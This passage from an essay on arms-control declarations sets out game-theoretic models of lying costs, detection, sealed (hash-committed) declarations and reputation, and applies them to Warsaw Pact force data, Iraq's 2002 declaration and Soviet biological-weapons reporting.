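If the rival knows that states hide 1,000 tanks, it will add 1,000 to every declared figure. A truthful state with 40,000 tanks will then look as if it has 41,000, so it too has a reason to understate. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik works out where this process ends.

Kartik starts from Crawford and Sobel's model and adds a cost of lying that grows faster than the lie. In a simple version, a state that has *m* missiles and declares *r* loses an extra *k*(*r* − *m*)², where *k* measures how costly lying is. Such a cost would arise, for instance, if the chance of detection were fixed and the penalty rose steeply with the size of the lie. It could also come from the work of falsifying records or from a dislike of lying.

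The state in the earlier example has up to 1,000 missiles and wants its rival to prepare for 50 more than it has. Here, *k* is 1/2.

| Missiles the state has | What it declares | What the rival prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 48 | 10 |
| 100 | 184 | 100 |
| 300 | 398 | 300 |
| 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 878 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 939 |

Nearly every state exaggerates, but the rival can still work out the true number except at the top of the range. A state with 300 missiles gains nothing by declaring 300, because the rival would infer that it has about 205. Exaggeration levels off at *b*/*k*, here 100 missiles, where the benefit of looking slightly stronger equals the extra cost of the lie. A state with no missiles tells the truth because it has no weaker state to set itself apart from.

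Nobody can credibly claim more than 1,000 missiles, so states with more than about 878 all declare 1,000, and the rival cannot tell them apart. Even so, the rival's typical error across the whole range is only about 12 missiles, compared with 126 when lying carries no penalty. Declarations approach the truth as the penalty becomes very large, while nearly every state declares the maximum as it approaches zero. If states want to look weaker than they are, the pattern reverses, and rivals cannot tell the smallest forces apart.

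All this lying is wasteful, much like the education in Spence's model, because the state bears the cost of lying without fooling its rival. As with costless talk, the rival has to know how far the state wants to mislead it, but here it must also know the cost of lying.

### When the rival can catch a lie

Lying is costly in Kartik's model, but the rival never finds out that a particular statement is false. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts this model with games in which the listener sometimes detects a lie.

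Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a game in which the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide and the receiver has a known probability of privately detecting a false claim. Balbuzanov shows that the sender may reveal everything even when the chance of detection is below 50 per cent.

The missile example suggests that a small chance of detection could be enough to deter lying. Suppose every state tells the truth and the rival believes it. A state with 450 missiles is tempted to declare 500, because the rival would then prepare for exactly as many as the state would like. That improves the state's payoff by 0.05², or 0.0025. But if the rival detects the lie and reacts by preparing for no missiles, the state loses 0.5², or 0.25. The lie is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 1 per cent. To deter lying when the declared force is small, the rival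 would instead have to prepare for 1,000 missiles.

A real rival is unlikely to react to a lie in an extreme way. If it caught a state lying about 500 missiles, it would probably fall back on its own estimate. If that estimate was 450, the liar would be no worse off than if it had been honest. So how well a small chance of detection deters lying depends on how the rival would react, and governments may not be able to commit themselves to an extreme reaction.

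Better detection can lead to more lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* analyses a speaker who commits to a reporting policy in advance. In the earlier example, the rival was 60 per cent sure that a state was within its treaty limit and needed to be 75 per cent sure to stop arming. A declaration of compliance would make it 75 per cent sure if half of violators made the same claim, so a government that could commit to a policy would lie half the time when it was over the limit. If the rival detected a fifth of lies, the government could lie 62.5 per cent of the time when over the limit, because undetected lies would still cover only half of violations. Neither side would be better or worse off than without detection. The rival would gain only once it could detect more than half of all lies. A rise in exposed lies is therefore not good evidence that governments have become more honest.

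### Figures the rival already knows

If a state declares honestly only because it fears exposure, its declaration is most believable where the rival's intelligence is best, which is also where the rival needs the declaration least. In the tank example, the rival's own intelligence misses discrepancies of up to 1,000 tanks. Even with a heavy penalty for a false declaration, the rival remains uncertain by 1,000 tanks, so it learns almost nothing from the declaration.

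A state making a declaration may not know what its rival knows. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival has an agent inside the defence ministry who sends it exact totals, and that otherwise it has no information. If the penalty for lying is four times the gain, the state will be honest whenever the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. It therefore declares the true figure, and a rival without an agent learns the exact total because the state thought it might have one.

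The risk of being caught is a better deterrent to lying when a declaration has many entries. Say a state declares totals in ten categories and its rival has good intelligence on two of them, but the state doesn't know which two. If it falsifies one total, the chance of being caught is 20 per cent. If it falsifies five, the chance is 78 per cent, and if it falsifies all ten, the rival is certain to catch it. If the state declares a single total for the whole army, the rival has only one figure to check.

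A potential liar's uncertainty about being caught can also disappear. A rival that publishes its own estimates shows the liar which figures will arouse no suspicion, and one that never challenges false figures, perhaps to protect its sources, gives the liar little reason to fear exposure. The Warsaw Pact's declarations of 1976 and 1989 both followed published or negotiated Western estimates, but neither declaration matched them.

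### The troop figures of 1976

NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna in October 1973 on reducing their forces in Central Europe. NATO wanted each side to cut its ground forces to about 700,000 men. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), the West first estimated that the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000. The Eastern governments gave no figures until June 1976, when they declared 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel.

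Western estimates of the Pact's ground forces for the same date were more than 150,000 higher, while the difference for the air forces was only 17,700. An August CIA (1976) briefing put the Pact's ground forces in Central Europe at 950,000, against 790,000 for NATO. *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976), a December Reuters report in The Press, mentions an independent estimate of about 925,000 for the Pact from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The Dutch delegate thought that too low, but it was still 120,000 above the Eastern figure.

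The Pact had a lot to gain from being believed. To reach the ceiling, it would have had to withdraw 105,000 ground troops by its own figures, about as many as NATO's 91,000, but more than 260,000 by Western estimates.

Brady suggests an innocent explanation for the gap. The West counted everyone who wore an army uniform, whereas the East counted everyone who did work normally assigned to ground forces. Soldiers who did other work would have appeared only in the West's total. In 1978 the two sides exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish troops. They updated their figures in 1980, and the gap was still about 150,000. It could have persisted because the two sides consistently used different counting rules, or because a government kept repeating a false figure.

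The West asked for figures for individual divisions, which might have shown the correct explanation. The East refused, arguing that the West was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised and could not promise that the extra detail would settle it. An honest government worried about spying could have given the same answer as a dishonest one, so the refusal was only weak evidence of deceit.

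Bluth, a historian of Soviet military policy, used East German archives opened after the Cold War to study how the East handled the dispute. He finds that the East tried to preserve its military advantages while limiting West German forces. These aims gave it a reason to undercount, but the archival evidence described here doesn't show whether officials knew that 805,000 was false.

NATO did not believe the figure and refused to base a treaty on it, so the Warsaw Pact gained nothing from it in the negotiations. The Pact also faced few consequences, since Western governments could not prove that the figure was a lie. The talks went on for years and ended without an agreement.

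### The defence ministers' meeting of 1988

By the late 1980s the Soviet leadership was preparing to publish totals for the whole Warsaw Pact. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records the Soviet minister, Dmitri Yazov, telling his colleagues in Warsaw on 15 July that the figures had to be accurate because the other side already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact published lower figures, he warned, Western intelligence would notice and accuse it of lying "before the entire world".

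Yazov also ruled out claiming more than the Pact had to hide its shortages, because he expected the West to check the figures on the spot and expose the deception. His fear of exposure came partly from inspections that did not yet exist but that the new arms control talks were likely to bring.

The minutes are unusually good evidence that a lying cost can influence a declaration, because Yazov was giving reasons to allies in private. But he may have had other motives. The Soviet government wanted an agreement, and a plausible figure would help it get one. Warning about exposure may also have been the easiest way to persuade reluctant allies. Prestige was also a concern. Yazov said that badly prepared publication would look like a victory for the Americans and West Germans, and the Polish minister wanted propaganda ready so that the West could not use the figures to justify a new arms race.

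The ministers intended to publish only totals, with no breakdown by country or theatre of war. Yazov also said that once they agreed on exact figures, they could decide what to put into storage. The minutes contain no explanation of this remark. Moving tanks into storage could reduce the total without making it false, if the counting rules left out stored tanks, as NATO's did.

Yazov probably overestimated how much the West knew. NATO's published estimate later that year was 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks, while the London institute's was 53,000, so Western counts differed by more than his margin of 1,000. The East German Ministry of State Security encouraged a high opinion of NATO's intelligence services. Its *Assessment of Adversary's Intelligence on Development of Warsaw Pact Forces, 1983-1985* (1985) described them as relentlessly gathering information from agents, technical sources and official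 channels. Such an overestimate fits the reply to the puzzle about believable figures, since a state's honesty depends on its own view of the risk of being caught.

Yazov's remark that "we can no longer hide anything" suggests he thought the Pact had once been able to hide things. The editors of the minutes say the internal debate had changed significantly by this time. This makes deliberate deception in earlier years more plausible, but Yazov did not say that the 1976 troop figures were false.

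### The figures of January 1989

In November 1988 NATO published its estimates and challenged the Warsaw Pact to do the same, as the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* describes. The Pact published its figures on 30 January 1989, in a full page of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* printed both sets of figures together.

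| | Pact forces: Pact figure | Pact forces: NATO figure | NATO forces: Pact figure | NATO forces: NATO figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,090,000 | 3,660,230 | 2,213,593 |
| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 16,424 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 71,560 | 43,400 | 57,060 | 14,458 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 70,330 | 71,000 | 46,990 | 35,351 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 11,465 | 44,200 | 18,070 | 18,240 |
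| Helicopters | 2,785 | 3,700 | 5,270 | 2,419 |

The Pact declared more tanks and artillery than NATO thought it had, but far fewer anti-tank weapons, which are mainly useful for defence. The two sides disagreed most about NATO's own forces. The Pact counted nearly twice as many NATO tanks and four times as much NATO artillery as NATO did.

The published figures fit what Yazov had told his allies in private six months earlier. He had said that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO, an artillery advantage of about 1.2 to 1, and roughly equal numbers of men. The published figures give 28,780 more tanks, an artillery ratio of 1.25 to 1, and totals of 3.6 and 3.7 million men. The Pact therefore seems to have published the figures its leaders used among themselves, though those could have been wrong or slanted.

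Much of the remaining gap came from counting rules. The Pact counted light tanks as tanks, while NATO counted only main battle tanks. The Pact included artillery from 75 millimetres upwards and NATO from 100 millimetres, and NATO had many guns between the two sizes. The Pact also counted naval and air force personnel. NATO had about twice as many sailors in and around Europe, so including them made the two alliances look more equal. The Pact's defence ministers said the figures showed "rough parity".

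The Pact's figures for its own forces could thus all have been true by its own rules while the overall claim was still misleading. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes lying from deception. In its model, a lie departs from what an agreed language prescribes, while deception leaves the listener with a false belief. A predictable exaggeration is a lie that deceives nobody, because the listener corrects for it. A literally true figure can also deceive a listener who expects exaggeration and corrects for it.

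Their model also shows a drawback of punishing false counts. The language of a declaration, such as a definition of "tank", captures military strength only with some error. If penalties for departing from the definition are severe, the state reports exactly what the definition covers, including the error. Suppose the error varies as much between states as strength does, and the cost of deceiving the rival is fixed at 1. Solving their equations for this case shows that raising the lying cost from 0.1 to 10 cuts average exaggeration from about nine times the typical spread in strength to a twentieth of it, but also cuts the share of the variation in strength that a rival can infer from 99 to 53 per cent. Penalties for miscounting tanks therefore need a definition of "tank" worth enforcing, which the two alliances did not have in January 1989.

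The first American reaction was sceptical. A State Department official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*) that the Pact had inflated NATO's strength by adding naval forces and American units with missions outside Europe. The official still welcomed the publication as a possible sign of greater openness. NATO's commander, General John Galvin, said his staff were examining some "confusing points" and that he did not accept the claim of rough parity.

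Two weeks later, American officials were calling the numbers "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. They welcomed the Pact's admission that it was well ahead in tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers. NATO planned to propose that each side cut these weapons to 95 per cent of NATO's current level. The Pact would then have to give up 44 tanks for each one NATO withdrew if NATO's figures were right, or 20 if the Pact's were.

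Officials accepted the Pact's reluctant admission that it had more tanks but rejected its convenient claim of parity. They already knew about the tanks, but they learned from the declaration how the Pact counted and how strong it thought NATO was, which satellites could not have shown them. A Western military attaché in Moscow said the Pact's assessment of NATO was in some ways as important as its account of its own forces.

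The contrast with 1976 fits the theory. The Soviet defence minister now thought the risk of exposure was high, and the declared figures were closer to Western estimates. But the Soviet government had also announced large unilateral cuts and accepted that the side with larger forces should cut more. It had less to gain from declaring a low figure, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change in the figures came from fear of exposure.

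### Sealed declarations

A state that fears its detailed list would help an attacker can make a sealed declaration, which fixes the list now and lets the state reveal parts of it later. The declaration relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text or find two texts that produce the same string.

1. The state writes an entry for each of its sites, giving the location and what is there.
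2. It adds a long random number to each entry. Without this, a rival could guess the contents by hashing every plausible entry. A total between 0 and 100,000 tanks has only 100,001 possible values, which a laptop could try almost at once.
3. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
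4. It publishes the root, which can be as short as 64 characters however long the list is.
5. To open an entry later, it hands over the entry, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root.

If there are four sites, the declaring state opens the fourth by supplying its entry, the hash of the third entry, and the combined hash of the first and second. The rival recalculates the root and compares it with the published one. If they match, the entry was in the original list, and the rival has learned nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

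The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites early in negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would serve as a set of targets if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea seal the list first and unseal it one site at a time as the negotiations progress.

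The tree has an entry for every point on a map grid. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, the grid covering North Korea and its surroundings has 151,200 points. Each entry would hold either a site or a sealed statement that nothing is there, and only 100 to 200 would hold sites. If American intelligence suspects a particular location, it can send the coordinates, and North Korea can open only that entry. If the entry lists a site, inspectors visit when the schedule allows. If it lists no site, a special inspection follows. Leaving a site out is therefore risky, which gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

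Each entry can also have layers. The outer layer might give the facility's type and location, and an inner layer, opened just before an inspection, might give the number of warheads. The entry also includes a random number from the other side, which proves that the state sealed the entry after receiving that number.

Partial checking is much more effective when inspectors choose entries at random. If a state lists 150 sites and has falsified 15 of the entries, inspectors who open ten at random have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, and opening twenty raises the chance to 90 per cent. When the gain from lying equals the penalty, ten would be enough to make honesty the better choice. If the state chooses the order, it can leave the false entries until last. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that the United States already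 knows about, which would show that it had sealed some true entries but provide little evidence about the rest.

### What a seal proves

A seal proves that the state has not altered an entry since sealing it, but not that the entry was true. Inspectors or intelligence agencies must check each opened entry, and a rival can find missing sites only by looking at places the list does not mention.

Sealing a total adds nothing if the state also publishes it. Once *Pravda* had printed the Warsaw Pact's figure of 59,470 tanks, the Pact could not secretly change it. Sealing becomes useful when a state publishes the total and seals the unit-by-unit list behind it. The total must then match a list that the rival may one day open, so a state that invents a total must also invent a consistent set of units.

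Sealing a declaration can also raise the chance of being caught, because it leaves time for evidence to emerge. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that defectors, archives or old satellite photographs will provide evidence that would expose a false entry once the list is opened. The chance that such evidence has emerged is about 40 per cent after ten years and passes 50 per cent after fourteen. A state that has sealed its list cannot adjust it to fit what its rival discovers in the meantime. But the leaders who sealed the list may have left office by the time it is opened, and a penalty that falls on their successors may not deter them. The state can also refuse to open the list, in which case the rival learns only that it refused.

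*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to individual warheads. It follows a suggestion in a 2005 report by the US National Academies that states could exchange sealed stockpile lists. Each time a state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds a sealed record linked to the previous one, so it cannot alter earlier records undetected. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the change obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing what the change was. The system combines American and Russian hash standards so that neither government has to trust the other's.

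Perry and Zhukov recognise that such a system depends on accurate records, but argue that the United States and Russia already have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate, because errors could lead to the loss or theft of a weapon. Maintaining a false second database would add to that danger, and foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. This makes it risky to falsify the records of warheads in the system. The argument is less persuasive for warheads kept out of the system altogether, since a government could track a small secret stock accurately in a separate file.

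### Checking later

In *Deferred Verification*, Podvig and Rodgers (2017) of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research propose that states make legally binding declarations of all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium, including the material inside nuclear weapons. Podvig (2018), in a paper also called *Deferred Verification*, explains that nuclear-armed states will never let inspectors examine the material in deployed warheads. Inspectors would therefore check that material only after the state removed it from weapons use.

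Suppose a state declares 100 tonnes of material, of which 60 are open to inspection and 40 are in weapons and closed facilities. As it dismantles weapons, it moves material into the open part, where inspectors can measure it with established methods. Once the closed part is empty, they should have accounted for 100 tonnes. If the closed part really held 45 tonnes, the state must either reveal the five undeclared tonnes or hide them for good.

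The total is public from the start, unlike a sealed list. Its credibility depends on whether the state expects to dismantle its weapons eventually, and whether inspectors could then notice the surplus. Records of past production are imprecise, and five tonnes could be within the margin of error, though inspectors can improve the records by studying old reactors and enrichment plants. A state that never intends to give up its weapons can declare any figure for the closed part, because nobody will measure it.

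## Reputation: whether a record of honest reporting earns belief

If a state that reports its forces every year is caught lying, its rivals may stop believing its later reports, in addition to any penalty for the lie itself. Economists use repeated games to work out when the fear of losing that belief is enough to keep a state honest without a court or inspector to punish it.

### How repetition can make honesty pay

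Let *v* be what a state gains each year from being believed, perhaps because its neighbours then spend less on weapons aimed at it. Let δ be the weight it puts on the future, so that a benefit next year counts for δ times as much as the same benefit today. The state is considering a lie that would bring a one-off gain of *G*. Its rival would find out within a year and never believe it again. By lying, the state gives up δ*v* next year, δ²*v* the year after, and so on for ever, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). It therefore does better to stay honest when

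*G* ≤ δ*v*/(1 − δ)

If *v* is 1 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 9, so the state would not tell a lie worth less than nine times the yearly value of being believed. The limit is 1 for an impatient government with a δ of 0.5 and 99 for a very patient one with a δ of 0.99.

Nobody has to enforce this punishment, since a rival that expects more lies has every reason to ignore the state's reports. But the babbling equilibrium can also repeat every year. If the rival ignores the reports from the start, *v* is zero and the state loses nothing by lying. The condition shows when honest reporting can last, but not how two hostile governments would establish it.

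### Telling the truth in order to be believed later

A rival that is unsure of a state's motives may hope to learn about them from its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust an informant who may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The informant becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. An enemy can tell the truth on small matters so that the listener will believe it when it lies about a large one.

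In 1944 British intelligence used a record of true reports to deceive Germany. The double agent Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, sent his German controllers many true reports, including a warning of the Normandy landings timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days after the landings he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks, though Garbo's message was only one part of the deception.

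Suppose a state makes two declarations, the first on a small matter and the second on a large one. The rival discovers any lie in the first before it hears the second. The rival initially thinks the state is 60 per cent likely to be a friend, who always reports honestly, and it acts on a declaration only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the declaration is true. An enemy gains 1 by deceiving the rival on the small matter and 10 on the large one, and δ is 0.9.

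If every enemy told the truth on the small matter, an honest first declaration would leave the rival 60 per cent sure that the state was a friend, and the rival would not act on the second declaration. Enemies would then have no reason to wait and would lie at once. In equilibrium, half the enemies lie on the small matter. The rival acts on the first declaration, which is true 80 per cent of the time, and then learns whether the state lied. A state that told the truth is now 75 per cent likely to be a friend, just enough for the rival to be willing to act on the second declaration. It does so about 11 per cent of the time, which makes waiting worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.11, or 1, to an enemy, the same as lying straight away.

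The clean record has raised the rival's belief that the government is friendly from 60 to 75 per cent, but it has ruled out only enemies too impatient to wait for a more valuable lie. Patient enemies have reported as honestly as friends. If a lie on the small matter would have gained nothing, the record might not raise the rival's belief at all, because an enemy would lose nothing by telling the truth. A government that has accurately reported its tank imports for twenty years has therefore given its neighbours little reason to believe it about a secret weapons programme.

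### Honesty as a diplomatic asset

The political scientist Anne Sartori applied similar reasoning to diplomacy in a 2002 article. In her theory, a government caught bluffing loses the ability to make others believe it, an ability it will need in later disputes it cares about. Governments therefore often tell the truth and concede minor matters so that others believe them on major ones. Sartori warns on MIT's *Research & Publications* page that the article's mathematics contains typos. The example below is simplified and uses invented numbers.

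Suppose a state has one dispute a year. Half of the disputes are worth 10 units to it and half are worth 2. It can win any dispute by fighting, but fighting does it 6 units of harm, so only the disputes worth 10 justify a fight. The rival gives way to a threat it believes, except in the one dispute in ten that is vital to the rival too, when it stands firm.

A state with a reputation for honesty makes threats only over important matters. It gains 10 if the rival gives way and 4 if it has to fight, or 9.4 on average. It gains nothing from minor disputes, which are half the total, so it averages 4.7 a year. A known bluffer has to fight for everything important and averages 2 a year, so the reputation is worth 2.7 a year. If the honest state bluffed in a minor dispute, it would gain 2 nine times out of ten, or 1.8 on average. The tenth time, the rival would stand firm, and the state would back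 down and lose 2.7 in every later year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those later losses are worth 24.3 today. The expected loss from bluffing is a tenth of that, or 2.43, which exceeds the expected gain of 1.8, so the state does better not to bluff.

Sartori's main example of a damaged reputation is China in 1950. China warned that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American leaders discounted the warning, and China then entered the war. Sartori argues that they discounted it partly because China had not carried out its earlier threats to take Taiwan.

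A reputation for honesty differs from a reputation for restraint. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player who announces its intended action before each round and whose preferences change from round to round. The player builds a reputation for keeping its word, not for always taking the same action. A government that announces both increases and cuts in its forces, and carries them out, could likewise become believable without seeming peaceful.

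Sartori's mechanism depends on rivals sometimes calling a bluff, but military declarations are seldom tested this way. When a government threatens to fight and its rival stands firm, the rival soon learns whether the threat was real. If a government declares 1,000 tanks but has 1,400, peacetime events may never reveal the difference.

### What a clean record proves if nobody can check it

A rival that detects few of a state's lies learns little from finding none. Suppose it thinks the state is equally likely to be always honest or to falsify its return one year in five. If the rival detects every lie, finding none in ten years reduces its estimate of the chance that the state is dishonest from 50 to about 10 per cent. If it detects only a fifth of lies, the estimate falls to 40 per cent. If it detects none, the estimate stays at 50 per cent, however long the record.

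A single exposed lie, by contrast, proves at once that the state is the dishonest type. A state therefore takes much longer to earn a good reputation than to lose one, even when its rivals reason perfectly.

A state also has less incentive to be honest if its lies are discovered rarely or late. The table starts from the earlier example, with *v* at 1 and δ at 0.9, and changes one assumption at a time.

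| Assumption | Largest one-off gain at which honesty still pays |
|---|---|
| The rival finds out within a year and never forgives | 9 |
| Only one lie in five ever comes to light | 1.8 |
| Every lie comes to light, but only after ten years | 3.5 |
| The rival starts believing the state again after five years | 3.7 |
| The government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, and cares nothing for its successor | 4.3 |

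A rival also loses by ignoring a state that has become honest, so it may be tempted to start listening again after a few years. A state that expects this has less to fear from being caught lying.

The last row reflects the more basic objection that the government that lies may not be the one that suffers the consequences. One reply is that reputations attach to countries as well as to leaders. Defence ministries keep the same staff and records when presidents change, and statistical research on military disputes has found that a country's past conduct affects how others treat it after a new leader takes over. That research concerns willingness to fight rather than honesty, though, and a new leader can sometimes disown a predecessor's lies.

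### Whether rivals judge by the past

The reputation argument assumes that governments look at a rival's record when deciding whether to believe that rival. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer (1996) and Daryl Press (2005) denied that governments do so in the way the theory requires. Both wrote about reputations for resolve, meaning willingness to fight, but their arguments would also apply to reputations for honesty.

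Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present military power and by what it has at stake. In his account of the Berlin crises, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines and let them pass, yet American leaders did not take his later threats less seriously. On this view, a rival would judge a declaration by what the state could hide and what it would gain by hiding it, and would care little about whether its earlier declarations were accurate.

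Mercer argues that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by someone's character and behaviour they welcome by the circumstances. If an enemy stands firm, they conclude that it is resolute, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice. By the same reasoning, a state would attribute a rival's honest declaration to fear of satellite detection and a false one to dishonesty. Adversaries could then get a reputation for lying but hardly earn one for honesty, however long they reported accurately.

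Statistical research on disputes supports a reply to Press, since it finds a strong relationship between a country's past behaviour and its chances of facing a new challenge. Students in Tingley and Walter's experiment also learned to ignore a defender's threats and rely on its past behaviour. But the students had little other evidence, while governments have intelligence agencies and many other sources. A record probably matters most when a rival has few other ways to judge a claim, as with an unverifiable declaration. But in that case the record itself is also least likely to have been checked.

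### When one occasion outweighs the rest

Reputation also keeps a state honest only if the state expects to make more declarations. Suppose two states will exchange ten annual declarations and then stop. In the tenth year, a state has no later declarations that need to be believed, so it lies if it gains by lying. Its rival expects this and ignores the tenth declaration. The state therefore has no reason to protect its reputation in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

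In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied a game in which a firm faces a series of possible competitors, and added a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If there is even a small chance that the firm likes to fight competitors, a firm that does not has good reason to imitate one that does until the series is nearly over. In the same way, a small chance that a government always reports honestly could lead a calculating government to report honestly for years. As in Sobel's model, the honesty breaks down towards the end.

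A single occasion when lying is unusually valuable can have the same effect as a last round. A state that turns down lies worth up to 9 will still tell one worth 50. A rival that sees such an occasion coming should disregard the state's declaration about it, however good the state's record. Such an occasion might arise before a surprise attack or, as some people expect, just before a state gains a decisive lead in AI.

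*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011) describes a similar worry among international lawyers. If exclusion from future treaties is the only penalty for breaking the law, the law might be powerless where security is at stake. Blandford replies that a violation can also serve as a focal point for treating the violator as a threat, which would make *v* larger than the value of a few treaties. The threat of hostility will still not deter a state that expects its lie to leave its enemies too weak to respond.

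Another reply is to divide a large opportunity to lie into smaller ones. If a state could gain 50 by lying about its whole arsenal, the two sides might agree on ten steps, each worth 5, and take each step only if the last proved honest. A lie at any step would then gain less than the limit of 9. This works only if the rival can check one step before taking the next, and if the advantage can be divided. Some advantages, such as surprise in an attack, cannot be.

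### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

Iraq is a clear case of a state that was not believed when its main claim was true. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave it 30 days to submit a complete account of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. On 7 December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages and stated that it had no banned weapons. Inspectors had returned to the country ten days earlier, so the declaration was not strictly unverified. But no inspection could quickly prove that Iraq was hiding nothing, so other governments had to judge the claim partly on trust.

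Iraq had a poor record of honest reporting. In April 1991 it declared that it had no biological weapons, and it held to this until July 1995, when it admitted having produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The next month, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, Iraq admitted that it had also loaded these agents into bombs and missile warheads. It had destroyed many weapons in secret in 1991, so it had few records to show what had become of them.

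Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had given no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax, which it put at about 8,500 litres. The United States called Iraq's declaration false and led an invasion in March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported that Iraq had held no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began, though it had found some old, abandoned chemical munitions.

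The formula for belief shows why the denial was such weak evidence. Suppose a government put the chance that Iraq had disarmed at 20 per cent. For four years Iraq had denied having biological weapons while it had them, and if still armed it could be expected to do so again, so a denial would leave the estimate at 20 per cent. If a state's record suggested that, when armed, it would admit to having weapons three times out of four, the same denial would raise the estimate to 50 per cent.

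Iraq's history was not the only reason for disbelieving its declaration. American intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had banned weapons, and Iraq had an obvious motive to conceal any it did have. Press's theory would predict much the same scepticism from these facts alone. Reputation more plausibly explains why the inspectors would not take Iraq's word that it had destroyed its old stocks, since the doubtful quantities came from years in which Iraq had lied about them. Governments that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, did not simply accept the declaration either, and asked for more inspections. They differed from the United States mainly over what to do about their doubts.

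Iraq's confessions also damaged its reputation, because its 1995 account, though more accurate, proved that its earlier declarations were lies. A government that finds a false figure in an old return has a similar reason to leave it there, so a system that relies on reputation can discourage corrections. The UN and other bodies that collect declarations could reduce this problem by treating voluntary corrections more leniently than exposed lies, though a dishonest government might then correct only what it expected others to find.

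### Biological weapons and forty years of unchecked reports

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty. The annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

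When the Soviet Union began filing reports under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, it left out a large biological weapons programme that breached the convention. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of this work. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, confirmed that the programme had existed.

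That was 17 years after the Soviet Union joined the convention. A hidden programme benefits its owner every year until someone exposes it, so the repeated-game condition changes slightly. With δ at 0.9 and exposure after 17 years, concealment is worthwhile if the programme is worth more than a fifth as much each year as being believed. If exposure took only one year, the programme would have to be worth more than nine times as much as being believed.

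The Soviet government may also have had little credibility to lose. The United States publicly accused it of violating the convention in January 1984, three years before the first reports. The suspicion came partly from a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet authorities had blamed on contaminated meat. American officials concluded that it came from a biological weapons facility, and Moscow later began to offer a few more details, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. If Washington was already ignoring Soviet statements about biology, *v* was close to zero and the Soviet government lost almost nothing by filing false reports.

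Pasechnik's revelations had limited consequences. Britain and the United States raised them privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, but still signed treaties with the Soviet Union on conventional forces in 1990 and long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Both treaties provided for inspections, so neither depended on trusting Soviet declarations. Inspections can therefore make agreements possible with a state that has lied about other weapons, but they also reduce the penalty for lying in areas that are not inspected.

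Yeltsin's admission gave a new government the chance to start afresh, but the US State Department (2025) does not think Russia took it. In its annual compliance report, the department calls Russia's later submissions "incomplete and misleading" and says Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. It adds that Russia has never disclosed the existence of its defence ministry's biological sites, including one at Sergiyev Posad that Russia is renovating at a cost of millions of dollars. It assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme, never ended it, and still has an offensive programme.

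### How many states report

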